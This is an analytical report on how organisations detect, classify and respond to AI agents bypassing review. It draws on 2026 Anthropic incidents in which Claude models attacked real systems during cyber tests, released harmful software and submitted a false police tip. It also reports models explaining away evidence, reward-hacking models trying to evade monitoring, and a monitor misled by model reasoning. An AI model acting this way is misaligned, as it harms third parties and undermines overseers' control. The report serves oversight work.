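When records are missing, a company may not discover that actions went around review until after they cause harm. Anthropic didn't log one employee's agent use, and it noticed that employee's sub-agents, which ran without permission checks, only after one of them had deleted a large number of jobs.

Anthropic believes the sub-agent meant to delete only its own jobs, which is plausible because agents often clean up after themselves. But the same jobs would have disappeared if the sub-agent had knowingly deleted other people's work to free up machines for its own jobs. An accidental deletion would call for clearer labels on jobs, and a deliberate one for changes to the model's training. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic has no monitoring record that could show which explanation is right.

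A cluster normally keeps some records of its own, so the loss of an agent's transcript doesn't make everything unknowable:

| Question after such an incident | Record that could answer it |
|---|---|
| Which jobs disappeared, and when? | The cluster's list of jobs |
| Which account deleted them? | The cluster's access log |
| Did the sub-agent think the jobs were its own? | The sub-agent's transcript |
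| Had its parent told it to delete anything? | The parent's messages to it |
| Did the other sub-agents do anything wrong? | Their transcripts, and partly the cluster's logs |

The last question may be the most troubling. People notice a mass deletion because their jobs disappear. A sub-agent that had only read confidential files would have disrupted nobody's work, and Anthropic might never have learned that any of the sub-agents existed. Companies that discover unlogged agents only through the damage they cause will find the clumsy ones before the ones that disrupt nothing.

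Reconciliation can help here too, if the company applies it to the monitor itself. Every call to a model uses computing power, so the servers that run the model can count each account's calls. The company can compare these counts with the calls recorded in the monitor's log. An account with 20,000 calls on the servers and none in the log would stand out, even if nobody had read its conversations.

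This check is only useful if someone acts on what it finds. In its August report, Anthropic said its offline monitoring still didn't cover all employees or all use of clusters with very sensitive resources, though it was working on this.

### Too many alarms

A monitor that reads more transcripts will also raise more false alarms. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a week, of which 20 are dangerous. The monitor checks every action, flags 90% of the dangerous ones, and wrongly flags 0.5% of the harmless ones. That makes 18 real alarms and about 5,000 false ones, so about one alarm in 280 is real. People who review such alarms come to expect each one to be false, and reviewers at Anthropic have dismissed correct warnings about training environments as false positives.

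Anthropic's second stage reduces false positives by a factor of about 185, according to thezvi, but in two cases it also discarded most of the true positives. If a filter like that kept 45% of the real alarms in the invented example, the researchers would see this:

| | False alarms | Real alarms | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the filter | 5,000 | 18 | 0.4% |
| With the filter | 27 | 8 | 23% |

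The filter removes ten of the 18 real alarms, so whether it is worth using depends on how many alarms people can read. If they have time for 50 a week and pick them at random from the unfiltered pile, they have about a one in six chance of seeing any real alarm. With the filter, they can read all 35 remaining alarms and see the eight real ones.

The losses matter more if they follow a pattern. thezvi points out that a filter that drops real alarms at random still leaves enough to reveal a repeated problem, while one that always drops the same kind of alarm could hide the problem indefinitely. Reading a few of the discarded alarms each week would hardly help, because with ten real ones among nearly 5,000, someone who read five a week would find one about every two years.

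The number of alarms also depends on what the monitor looks for. Anthropic's monitors search for particular kinds of behaviour, including deception of the user, deliberate sabotage, weakened security and attempts to make an agent harder to observe. thezvi would add anything that the monitor can't explain. Investigators often learn something new from odd transcripts, but plenty of ordinary work looks odd to a model that lacks the background. Unexplained cases should probably have a small separate quota, so that they can't crowd out the clear ones.

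Companies also have to be careful about using alarms to train their models. A model that loses reward whenever the monitor flags it may learn to avoid being flagged without learning to behave better. Anthropic says it modified the monitor it built for its training environments to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade it.

### Testing the monitors

Testing a monitor with planted examples can measure its miss rate much faster than waiting for real incidents. GovAI reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both use synthetic attacks, which are transcripts staff write to include the kind of harmful action a badly behaved agent might take. Each company then counts how many of these its monitors flag.

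A flag is only one step on the way to discovery. The monitor has to check the action and flag it, the filter has to keep the alarm, and a person has to recognise it as serious. Multiplying these gives the chance of finding a single dangerous action:

chance of discovery = share checked × share flagged × share kept × share recognised

If the monitor checks 25% of actions and flags 90% of the dangerous ones it checks, the filter keeps 45% of those, and the reader recognises 80% of what remains, the chance of catching a dangerous action is 0.25 × 0.9 × 0.45 × 0.8, or about 8%. A company that published only the 90% figure would give outsiders the impression that the chance was much higher.

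GovAI found that Anthropic had published how often its monitors flagged the synthetic attacks but not how many of them reached a human reviewer. Anthropic's August report has since supplied some of the missing figures, including how many attacks were lost at the second stage. OpenAI reported that its monitor had flagged every transcript that employees had independently flagged. GovAI points out that this is weak evidence if employees notice only obvious misbehaviour.

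GovAI recommends that companies publish the share of outputs they monitor in each kind of deployment, the share of synthetic attacks that reach a person, the share of those that the person escalates, and how long detection takes. The synthetic attacks have to resemble real ones, which is hard to judge. A company can copy its own past incidents, as Anthropic did with overeager actions, but the monitor's developers will have seen those incidents and may have built it to catch them.

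A test may also cover less of the system than readers assume. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) described an attempt to break the company's monitoring of training runs. Three days after publication, Anthropic clarified that the testers had examined one key component, not the full system. In the same document, Anthropic acknowledged errors in its monitoring processes during the development of Claude Mythos Preview. It judged that these errors posed no significant risk with that model, but that the same standard of rigour would not be enough for more capable models.

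Handing a monitor a prepared transcript tests whether the monitor recognises the action in it, but not whether the company would have recorded that action. A monitor could have scored 100% on such a test while the unlogged sub-agents were running. In a better test, a member of staff would run a harmless but suspicious-looking action from an ordinary developer's machine and see whether anyone calls. To test reconciliation, an administrator could change a dummy customer's address without approval and check whether the change appears on the next morning's list.

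These live tests take more work, and a reviewer who mistakes one for a real attack may shut down systems that people need, so someone reviewers can reach should keep a list of the tests. The company also needs to run enough tests to estimate the monitor's miss rate. If the monitor catches all of 30 seeded actions, its true miss rate could still be almost 10%, at the 95% confidence level. Catching about 300 in a row would lower that limit to 1%.

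### Recording the staff

Everything so far requires a company to record what its employees do, and many employees will object. People ask coding agents about their health or complain about a manager, and a complete record of their sessions shows when they work, how often they get stuck and what they don't know. A manager could use it to rank employees. The record is also a tempting target for intruders, since it may contain passwords and customers' data.

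Anthropic aims for an "eyes on everything" state in its AI development. The plan, as quoted by thezvi, is to log all critical development activity and use AI to search the logs for security threats and concerning behaviour by insiders, both human and AI.

Recording less would address much of the objection. Reconciliation needs the account, the action, the target and the time, but not the conversation that led to the change. Counting each account's calls doesn't require their contents either. Where monitoring requires reading transcripts, a model can read them first, so that people see only the few it flags. The company can also forbid using these records in performance reviews, log every time someone opens one, and tell staff exactly what it collects.

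These measures don't remove the conflict completely. Whether a deletion was unauthorised may depend on what the employee asked the agent to do, so an investigator will sometimes have to read the employee's words. A promise not to use the records for appraisal also depends on the employer's good faith, and an employee may have no way to check whether the employer keeps it.

Surveillance can also reduce how much of the work a company sees. If developers feel watched, some will move their work to a personal account or to an agent on their own laptop. The office workers in earlier studies did something similar when they devised their own security arrangements because the official ones got in their way. The company would then have detailed records only of its most cooperative employees. Even a company that cares little about privacy therefore has a practical reason to keep monitoring modest.

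Deciding how long to keep the records is harder. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic is moving towards keeping customers' data for 30 days on its most capable models, including data from customers who had arranged for it to keep none. The company wants to do this because some attacks look harmless in any single request, and it says it has caught several only by examining many requests over time. But Anthropic didn't find its own January incident until August, and it could examine the human-feedback conversations only because it had kept them for up to eleven months. If it had kept those records for only 30 days, it would have had little to search.

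One compromise is to keep the short records of actions for a year or more and delete the full transcripts much sooner. The short records would still show that 18 customers disappeared at 17:31 and which account deleted them, but not the reason, which Anthropic also could not establish for the deleted jobs. A company therefore has good reason to keep agents' full transcripts for longer on its most sensitive systems, and to tell staff this before they start work there.

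## How organisations classify bypasses

Even if investigators find out who deleted the 18 customer accounts at 17:31, they still have to classify the event. If an administrator was clearing out old accounts and forgot to ask for approval, a conversation may be enough. If an agent had found the administrator's password in a file, the company would need to look for every other agent that could read that file.

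Single words such as "accidental" or "serious" make poor classifications, because each one answers several questions at once. At least five are worth keeping apart:

| Question | For the 18 deleted customers |
|---|---|
| Who or what bypassed review? | An administrator, an agent with the administrator's password, or a script that never sent its deletions to the gate |
| Did the rules permit it? | No approval exists, but an exemption for maintenance might cover it |
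| Did anyone intend it? | Someone may have meant to delete these customers, meant to delete others, or not known that review applied |
| How far did exposure reach? | Anyone with the password could have deleted every customer |
| What harm followed? | Little, if the company restores the records within thirty days |

Whether a bypass was deliberate, whether it was permitted and whether it did harm are separate questions. The engineer who restored 25 customers and asked for approval afterwards acted deliberately and without permission, but probably did some good.

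Calling a bypass an "escape" can prejudge whether the model made its own way out. An editor's note on Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* corrects the story to clarify that, by Anthropic's account, its models had not "escaped" their test environment. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the environment connected to the internet, whereas OpenAI's models had made their own way out.

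### Errors and violations

The psychologist James Reason, who studied industrial and transport accidents, separated errors from violations in his book *Human Error* (1990). In an error, people fail to do what they meant to do, or carry out a plan that was wrong from the start. An administrator who types the wrong customer number has made a slip, and one who forgets to request approval has had a lapse. One who deletes real customer records, believing they are test data, has made a mistake. In a violation, someone knowingly breaks a rule, usually without wanting to cause harm.

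Safety specialists commonly divide violations into three kinds:

- A routine violation has become the normal way to work, as copying patients' barcodes may have on some hospital wards.
- A situational violation happens because circumstances make the rule hard or impossible to follow, as when a wristband won't scan.
- An exceptional violation is a rare response to something unusual. An engineer with no emergency procedure who kills a frozen job at three in the morning has probably committed one.

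The scheme helps investigators find causes. Reminding people of a rule does little to prevent slips, because they already knew the rule, or situational violations, because they still can't follow it. James Reason also distinguished the active failure at the moment of an accident from latent conditions, which are earlier decisions about design, staffing or training that made the accident likely.

To use the scheme, an investigator has to know which rule applied and what the person intended. A developer whose allow-rule exempts far more commands than they realised has broken company policy without knowing it, so the case doesn't fit neatly into either category.

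### Just culture

Hospitals and airlines depend on staff to report their own mistakes, and people who expect punishment tend to keep quiet. "Just culture" is an attempt to decide fairly which conduct deserves blame. David Marx, an engineer and lawyer, developed a widely used version that separates three kinds of conduct. Human error is inadvertent. At-risk behaviour is a choice that increases risk, made by someone who doesn't recognise the risk or wrongly thinks it is justified. Recklessness is consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk.

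A data manager who approves a deletion list without reading it, after a hundred harmless lists, has probably shown at-risk behaviour. If the manager knows that the list includes customers with unpaid invoices and approves it anyway to get home on time, the behaviour is reckless, even though the same records are lost in both cases.

James Reason popularised the substitution test, in which an investigator asks whether a colleague with the same training would probably have done the same thing in the same position. If so, blaming the individual achieves little, because the next person will do it too. But when everyone on a ward takes the same shortcut, they all pass the test. The safety researcher Sidney Dekker raises a deeper objection, that people decide where the line between acceptable and unacceptable conduct falls, so it matters who decides. For example, a manager who met targets because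 staff skipped review is badly placed to judge whether skipping it was reckless.

### Audit grades

Auditors of companies listed in the United States grade failures in the controls that keep accounts accurate. A deficiency exists when the design or operation of a control doesn't let staff prevent or detect errors in time. A material weakness exists when there is a reasonable possibility that an error large enough to matter to investors won't be prevented or detected in time. A significant deficiency is less severe than a material weakness but important enough to deserve the attention of those who oversee financial reporting.

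The grade depends on how likely an error is and how large it could be, not on whether one has happened. Suppose 30 people know the administrator's password, and the database log shows no unapproved deletions all year. Someone who classifies only harm would have nothing to classify, but an auditor would want to know how many records those 30 people could delete before anyone noticed. Nightly reconciliation might lower the grade if it works. Auditors also consider deficiencies in combination. A shared password and a log that administrators can edit may each look minor, but together they let someone delete customer records without leaving a trace.

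A single material weakness prevents management from reporting that the company's controls are effective, so investors can use the grades to judge whether to rely on those controls. By this standard, the exemption that switched off Anthropic's biological filters for human-feedback traffic was a grave failure, even though staff found no clearly concerning misuse.

These grades are hard to apply to AI because they depend on the word "material". Accountants can ask whether an error would affect an investor's decision, but AI companies have no agreed equivalent. One company might call the loss of a customer database material, while another might reserve the word for a catastrophe. The grades also don't record who bypassed the control or why.

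### Anthropic's causes and scales

The engineers who built Claude Code's auto mode sorted dangerous actions by cause. Anthropic lists four:

- Overeagerness: the agent understands the user's goal but goes further than the user would approve.
- Honest mistake: the agent misjudges what an action will affect, for example by taking a shared resource for one used only in testing.
- Injected instructions: hostile text in a file or web page diverts the agent from the user's task.
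- Misaligned model: in the usual case, the agent pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote in March 2026 that it didn't currently see this in practice.

Auto mode blocks the action whatever its cause, so the distinction between causes has little effect on what gets blocked. It mattered to the designers because they tuned the classifier to overeagerness and honest mistakes, the two causes for which they had real examples.

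To compare manual approval with auto mode, Anthropic graded sessions on two scales from 0 to 10, one for the severity of harm and one for how explicitly the user asked for the action. On the severity scale, overwriting a scratch file, which anyone can reverse, scores 0, deleting rows from a live database scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10. Together, the scales distinguish serious harm that a user requested from serious harm that the agent caused on its own initiative.

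Anthropic gives example scores for severity but none for explicitness, and a model did the grading, so outsiders would struggle to reproduce the explicitness scores. An explicit request can also be unauthorised, as when a developer clearly asks for a deletion that company policy reserves for the data manager.

In October 2026, Anthropic grouped a set of milder cases by what Claude had done, such as submitting a sensitive form on a real website, without assigning each group a cause. Investigators are more likely to agree on what an agent did than on its motive. But two cases with the same label may need different fixes if one agent misread its instructions and the other ignored them.

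### The July 2026 incidents

The three incidents that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July 2026 test all these schemes, because the company changed its own classification within six weeks. In each incident, a model in a cybersecurity exercise had to find a hidden piece of data on a fictional company's computers. The instructions set no limits on where the model could look and wrongly stated that it had no internet access, and the models attacked real organisations.

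Anthropic at first judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". It argued that the models had received false information and had, "arguably reasonably", taken real systems for simulated ones. The company had identified the incidents only six days earlier and relied largely on the models' written reasoning. It also cited a "blameless postmortem culture", the engineering custom of looking for faults in the system instead of in individuals. The custom exists so that people will speak freely. A model does not need that protection, and its behaviour may be one of the faults that need repair.

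By 31 August Anthropic was describing a failure of operational security and two alignment issues, though it hadn't yet established whether the models had knowingly ignored signs that the systems were real. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, added a fourth incident and gave a firmer judgement. It named biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify its actions, and recklessness, in which it keeps pursuing its task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed."

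Most of the new evidence came from replaying the incidents. Researchers stopped a recorded session at a chosen point, changed something in it or asked a question, and let the model continue. They did this most thoroughly with Claude Mythos 5, whose conduct worried them most:

| What researchers did | What Mythos 5 did |
|---|---|
| Showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence by itself | The copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly said so only three times, or about 1% |
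| Added signs that the systems were real, just before it committed to its plan | It wrote that they might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but took the unsanctioned action about as often as before |
| Stated outright that a system was on the public internet | It never continued by its original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated substitute |
| Asked whether its actions could cause real harm | It acknowledged the possibility in 13% of answers, and in 27% when told that the answer was private |
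| Reminded it which systems were in scope | It stopped in 90% of replays if the reminder came immediately before its next step, and in 40% if three steps had passed |

An agent that is only misinformed should change course as contrary evidence builds up. Mythos 5 changed what it wrote about the evidence far more than it changed what it did, which is the best reason for giving up the July classification. However, an unambiguous statement stopped the original plan, and Anthropic found no sign that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone. Tools for inspecting its internal activity showed hints of doubts that it never wrote down, but Anthropic treats those results as inconclusive.

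The other models failed differently from Mythos 5, which had explained away evidence about what was real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but misjudged its own authority, assuming that the company was part of the exercise. In the replays, it acted against the company's system in 69% of runs. Adding a record that showed the business was several years old barely changed the rate, to 67%. Adding a notice that access was not permitted reduced it to 23%, and in nearly all of those runs the model read from the system without changing anything.

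In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 made its own target unreachable and tried to end the exercise. The command for giving up didn't work because of another configuration error. The model tried to give up seven more times, and between attempts it attacked a third party. This is close to a situational violation, since the approved way to stop didn't work. An experiment with an internal research model supports that reading. That model had started attacking outsiders after its target shut down. When researchers gave it a working way to abandon the task without penalty, it abandoned the task within four steps of the shutdown in every replay.

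In one test, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, allowed internet access deliberately, not through a configuration error. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 still went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. UK AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 runs across several models, 17 of them by Mythos 5. The models' instructions still matter, because Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that nobody had told the models to avoid the internet.

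Anthropic still believes that proper isolation would have prevented its own incidents, so it keeps the operational explanation alongside the newer one. It also links part of the model's misbehaviour to an organisational decision. While developing Mythos 5, Anthropic trained one version with exercises that rewarded the model for accepting failure when something legitimately blocked a task, and another version without them. Employees found the version without them much more usable, and its alignment scores were only slightly worse, so Anthropic chose it. The company now thinks that removing the exercises was a mistake and likely contributed to the model's unusual misalignment, which makes the decision a latent condition in Reason's terms.

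### Four cases under five schemes

The schemes often disagree even about short cases. Consider these four:

1. A nurse scans a copy of a patient's barcode from the doorjamb and gives the right patient the right medicine.
2. A user tells an agent to "cancel my job". The agent picks the job with the most similar name and cancels it, but the job belongs to a colleague. (Anthropic's auto mode is designed to block such an attempt. Suppose here that nothing does.)
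3. During a long session at Anthropic, an agent tries to kill processes across about two thousand pods (groups of running programs) and queues deletions that would destroy training jobs on hundreds of processors. Auto mode blocks the commands.
4. Mythos 5 attacks real systems in the July incident.

| Case | Reason | Just culture | Audit grade | Anthropic's causes | Anthropic's scales |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
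| Copied barcode | Routine or situational violation | At-risk behaviour | Material weakness, if common | Not applicable | Harm 0 |
| Colleague's job | Mistake | Human error or at-risk behaviour | Significant deficiency, if agents can cancel anyone's job | Honest mistake or overeagerness | Harm perhaps 4; partly asked for |
| Blocked shutdown | Depends on why the agent did it | Depends on what it knew | Deficiency at most, if the gate is reliable | Honest mistake or overeagerness | Harm 0, or 8 if it had run |
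| Mythos 5 | Mistake or exceptional violation | At-risk behaviour or recklessness | Material weakness | Overeagerness fits best | Harm 7 or more; user asked for an attack on a fictional target |

The scores are rough guesses, and someone who knew more about a case could change several entries. The disagreements would remain, because each scheme leaves out something that another measures.

Scanning a copy of a patient's barcode ranks lowest when bypasses are classified by severity of harm, but an auditor might rank it near the top. If nurses commonly scan copies, the hospital can no longer assume that a successful scan means the patient was there. The next patient could get the wrong medicine without anything unusual appearing in the log.

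The incident with the colleague's job could be classified in two ways. The agent wrongly thought the job was the user's, which is an honest mistake. But it could have asked, and going ahead without asking is typical of overeagerness. A company that classifies the incident as an honest mistake is likely to make job names clearer, while one that classifies it as overeagerness is likely to change when the agent asks. If a company allows only one cause per incident, it will record only part of the problem.

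In the Mythos 5 case, Anthropic's use of "misalignment" conflicts with its earlier auto mode scheme. Under that scheme, the standard case of misalignment is an agent pursuing its own goal. The September assessment called the behaviour misalignment even though it found no goal beyond the assigned task. Applied strictly, the auto mode scheme would classify the incident as overeagerness, the same category as an agent that deleted too many old code branches. The severity scale would distinguish the two incidents only by their harm.

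### Judging by outcome

People tend to judge a decision more harshly when it turns out badly. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey found in 1988 that participants rated the same medical decision as worse if they learned the patient had died, even though the doctor knew the same facts in both cases. Investigators of bypasses may judge them with the same bias, because they nearly always know the outcome before they start.

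Anthropic's incidents show that a model's conduct and the resulting harm can differ greatly in seriousness. Anthropic called Opus 4.7's incident the most serious in impact because the model had reached several hundred rows of a real company's data. Yet it was most concerned about the conduct of Mythos 5, which had released harmful software. A public software site removed the software within an hour, but it had already run on 15 outside systems. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security firms that install new software to check it. If a hospital had installed it first, the model's conduct would have been the same, but the harm would probably have been much worse.

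Good outcomes can mislead too. In July, Anthropic took some encouragement from the internal research model, which had stopped its attack after recognising a real company. When researchers replayed the session from that moment, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of attempts. If every further ten actions carried the same independent chance, the probability of stopping within 100 would be

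1 − (1 − 0.055)^10 ≈ 43%

If its decisions were strongly correlated, it might have continued indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know how strongly correlated they were, but in either case the stop was weak evidence of good judgement.

An organisation that counts only harm will ignore near misses. Recording what prevented the harm helps an organisation grade its controls. At Anthropic, a gate built for the purpose stopped the mass shutdown. In the British test, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, AISI found no resulting real-world harm, and an outside developer refused malicious code that the model had submitted. AISI could not have counted on that developer's vigilance, so the controls in its test deserve a worse grade than those at Anthropic.

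Even when a deliberate control blocks an action, the record can make a company look safer than it is. Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment with paid testers. At that rate, if its errors were independent, it would block ten similar commands in a row only about 31% of the time (0.89^10). A company should therefore be more worried than reassured by a log of ten blocked shutdowns.

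When reviewers score bypasses by what could have happened, an imaginative reviewer can see a possible catastrophe in almost any command. If every near miss scores 8, nobody can tell which to examine first. The auditors' requirement of a "reasonable possibility" helps to limit such speculation. A reviewer can score both the harm that happened and the worst harm that was reasonably likely, and explain any gap between the two.

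### Can a model intend a bypass?

Three of the schemes depend partly on what someone knew or intended, and it isn't obvious that a language model knows or intends anything. Anthropic's researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to believe something. AISI's researchers were unsure when the agent in their test understood that its actions were real.

Some of the confusion comes from different definitions of "reckless". In just culture, a reckless person is aware of the danger. Anthropic defines recklessness as a tendency to press on despite possible harm, with or without awareness. A model that had argued itself into believing it was in a simulation could be reckless by Anthropic's definition and only "at-risk" by Marx's. Readers who assume the hospital meaning will therefore think the September assessment claims awareness of the danger, which Anthropic's definition doesn't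 require.

An organisation can make progress on classifying bypasses without settling whether models have intentions. Investigators infer people's intentions partly from how their conduct responds to what they learn. Similarly, if Opus 4.7 acts less often after reading that access is forbidden, its behaviour depends on apparent permission. Replays also allow an almost literal substitution test, in which other models are put in the same position. At the point where Mythos 5 committed to its plan, it held back in about 23% of replays, while Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 held back every time. That suggests a fault in Mythos 5 and not just in its circumstances. At the corresponding point in the internal research model's session, Opus 5 almost always went ahead too, so the circumstances were probably more to blame there.

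Investigators can put a model back in the same situation a hundred times, which they can't do with a nurse, so in this respect the evidence about models is better than the evidence about people. It is worse in other respects, because the model's answers changed with the wording of the question, edited evidence may look artificial, and a replay that starts halfway through includes the harmful steps already taken. Fresh simulations don't include those earlier steps, but the model can recognise that they are simulations. Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in 82% of simulated runs, and in those runs it had always first concluded, correctly, that something about the situation was fake.

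The model's own account needs particular caution because it can mislead whoever reads it. One of Anthropic's offline monitors flagged about 1% of the actions in the Mythos 5 transcript with the model's reasoning included, and about 50% with it removed. Anthropic's July classification had relied on the same kind of evidence. An incident record should therefore keep what the model wrote about its beliefs separate from what investigators concluded, so that investigators can revise their conclusions if replays or other tests contradict them.

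## How organisations respond to a bypass

Investigators may need weeks to work out why 18 customer records disappeared from the database at 17:31, but the company can't leave the administrator's password in use for that long. It has to act on a rough guess and correct any mistakes later.

Suppose the nightly reconciliation turns up the deletion on Wednesday morning, and the database log shows that the connection came from the machine where the company's AI agent runs. An hour later, someone finds the administrator's password in a settings file that the agent can read. The response then has eight steps:

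| Step | What the company does |
|---|---|
| Stop the action | Pauses the agent and its helpers, and suspends the job that permanently erases deleted records after thirty days |
| Withdraw access | Changes the password and disconnects every session that is still using the account |
| Preserve records | Copies the database log, the agent's transcript and the settings file to storage that nobody involved can edit |
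| Search for similar cases | Lists everything the administrator account has done since the password first appeared in the file |
| Tell those affected | Informs the data manager at once, then the 18 customers and the regulator if necessary |
| Repair the path | Restores the records, leaves only the executor with permission to delete customers, and fixes whatever sent the agent looking for a password |
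| Decide on accountability | Establishes who saved the password there, who knew about it, and who must finish the repair by what date |
| Check that the repair works | Tries the old route again with a dummy customer |

The early steps can conflict. Killing the agent is the fastest way to stop it, but may destroy whatever its software hasn't yet written to the transcript, so pausing the agent is better unless it is doing damage. Deleting the password from the settings file before anyone copies the file could erase the evidence of when the password was added.

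Changing the password may not cut off an agent that is already connected, because in many databases a new password applies only to new logins. The change will also break every script that relied on the old password, which tempts people to put it off until the weekend. But each failure reveals another program that had an administrator's powers.

The search should cover more than this agent's deletions, because other agents may have read the same file and this agent may have found passwords elsewhere. It should start from the day someone saved the password, which may be a year before the deletion.

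Organisations often have to tell people about a bypass before they finish investigating it. Under EU data protection law, the accidental destruction of personal data can count as a breach even if nobody stole anything. The company then generally has 72 hours from becoming aware of the breach to tell the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The company may not have to report the loss of 18 records that it can restore the same day, but it needs to know who was affected before it can decide.

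A company can usually leave the question of blame until later. The engineer who saved the password may be the only person who remembers which other files contain it, and will probably speak more openly before the company has decided whom to discipline.

The last step takes longest because a failed login with the old password shows only that one route is closed, not that the agent or its users have stopped looking for others. If unapproved deletions used to turn up at random about twice a month, there would be a 14% chance (e^(−2)) of a month with none even if the repair had changed nothing. The chance of three months with none would be 0.2% (e^(−6)). The company should also measure how long an urgent deletion now takes by the approved route, because a repair that makes that route much slower will give people a reason to find a new way around it.

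### Anthropic's measures after July 2026

After the July incidents, in which Claude models attacked real organisations during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic halted all its cybersecurity evaluations before it understood what had gone wrong. It did so on 23 July, the day it began reviewing transcripts. It later also paused outside testers' cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models and, for several weeks, its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments. Most of this work had resumed by the end of August, but some environments stayed closed until someone could review them by hand or Anthropic had improved the classifier that monitors them.

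Anthropic used the pause to build the classifier that blocks escape attempts in real time. It also moved its high-risk internal cybersecurity tests to stronger isolation and had unreleased models look for weaknesses in that isolation so that engineers could fix them. The test that went wrong at the UK's AI Security Institute had internet access deliberately switched on. According to Anthropic, the institute no longer enables internet access by default in its cybersecurity tests.

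After its first search for similar cases missed an incident, Anthropic widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including those from training environments, sub-agents and many tests unrelated to cybersecurity. An initial filter looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts (about 2%), which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and nothing else of similar severity.

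The search found all four known incidents again, which is encouraging, but four is a small number. A search that caught only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time (0.5⁴). Anthropic also knew what these four looked like when it designed the search. The first pass would miss any transcript that showed no sign of the internet, though it's hard to see how a model could attack an outside system without leaving an address in the transcript.

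Because the incidents happened in a third party's environment, Anthropic could not prevent a repeat by changing only its own systems. It asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards to accept a set of conditions. Most of them answer something that went wrong:

| Condition for outside testers | What it addresses |
|---|---|
| No internet access by default, with a check of the configuration before every evaluation | Someone had left internet access open by mistake |
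| The model first tries to find a way out of the sandbox, offline and under close supervision, and must stop and report if it succeeds | OpenAI's models had escaped through an unknown flaw |
| The tester confirms that the exercise can be solved | Agents look for other routes when a target is offline |
| The prompt sets out the targets and permitted actions, and gives limits as instructions | The prompts had set no limits and had wrongly said there was no internet access |
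| A monitor that knows the limits runs throughout, alerts a person and ends the exercise if the model exceeds them | Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts, afterwards |

Telling a model what it should not do, rather than what it cannot do, takes little effort and is probably underrated. If a model is told "You do not have internet access" and this is false, it has a reason to explain away evidence that a system is real. The instruction "You should not access the internet" still applies when someone has misconfigured the network.

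Anthropic's later experiment with its research model suggests that a working command for giving up would have been more useful in the January incident than confirming beforehand that the exercise could be solved. That check would not have prevented the incident, because the model involved made its own target unreachable partway through.

Under the monitoring condition, Anthropic wants the monitor to read the model's thinking as well as its actions and network traffic. But one of Anthropic's own monitors flagged far fewer of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning. Telling the monitor the limits of the exercise may make it harder to mislead, but a tester would be wise to run a second monitor that reads only the actions.

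An earlier repair effort at Anthropic was large but missed the area where the next problem occurred. In April, the company made security its top priority and moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old job, and most had done so by early summer. Anthropic acknowledges that the work missed evaluations, especially third-party ones.

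None of these controls changes what the models are inclined to do. Anthropic suspected that flawed training environments, where a model can earn rewards by cheating, had contributed to the incidents. To test this, it trained a large model on 80 such environments. In simulations, that model broke out of its sandbox, attacked simulated outside systems and tried to get around safety monitoring in order to cheat. Anthropic's released models did not behave as badly in the same simulations. The experiment shows that rewarding cheating can produce this kind of behaviour, but not how much it contributed to the July incidents. Anthropic doesn't regard cheating in training as the only cause.

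Anthropic also arranged for METR to investigate independently, and published the Mythos 5 transcript so that others could check its analysis. The company had already revised its first explanation, and outsiders could not have challenged either version without the evidence.

### The false tip to Philadelphia police

Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, writes that Anthropic's wider search first looked for incidents as severe as those it had already reported and found none. Anthropic then looked for milder ones in which Claude had interacted with real websites in unintended ways, and published the results on 9 October. In one case, Claude had exploited a software flaw on a university's server, and in another it had queried a state agency's database without paying the fee.

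The case that drew the most attention involved Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. On 18 July it was assigned to invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that one of the pages was PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect information about unsolved killings. The model filled in and submitted the site's form, indicating that it might know something about one of the murders.

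The police did not know about the false tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) confirms the date. They then found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam; nobody had forwarded it to them. Police officials later met Anthropic's representatives, according to *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (2026).

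The notification came 81 days after the tip, and the police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The dates don't show how much of that time Anthropic spent finding the case and how much it spent deciding what to do. Looking for the most serious incidents first was sensible, but people affected by a less serious one waited longer as a result. Anthropic could have told the police as soon as a person had confirmed the submission, since the police didn't need a finished report to check their own records.

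Anthropic judged that the cases it identified had "minimal real-world impact". That seems fair for the false tip, since no detective acted on it. But the tip stopped at the police website's spam folder, and Anthropic's controls played no part in that. The police stressed that unsolved cases involve real victims and grieving families, and a more convincing tip might have taken up days of investigators' time.

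Some of the affected websites belonged to federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that the disclosure prompted the White House to direct AI companies to secure their systems.

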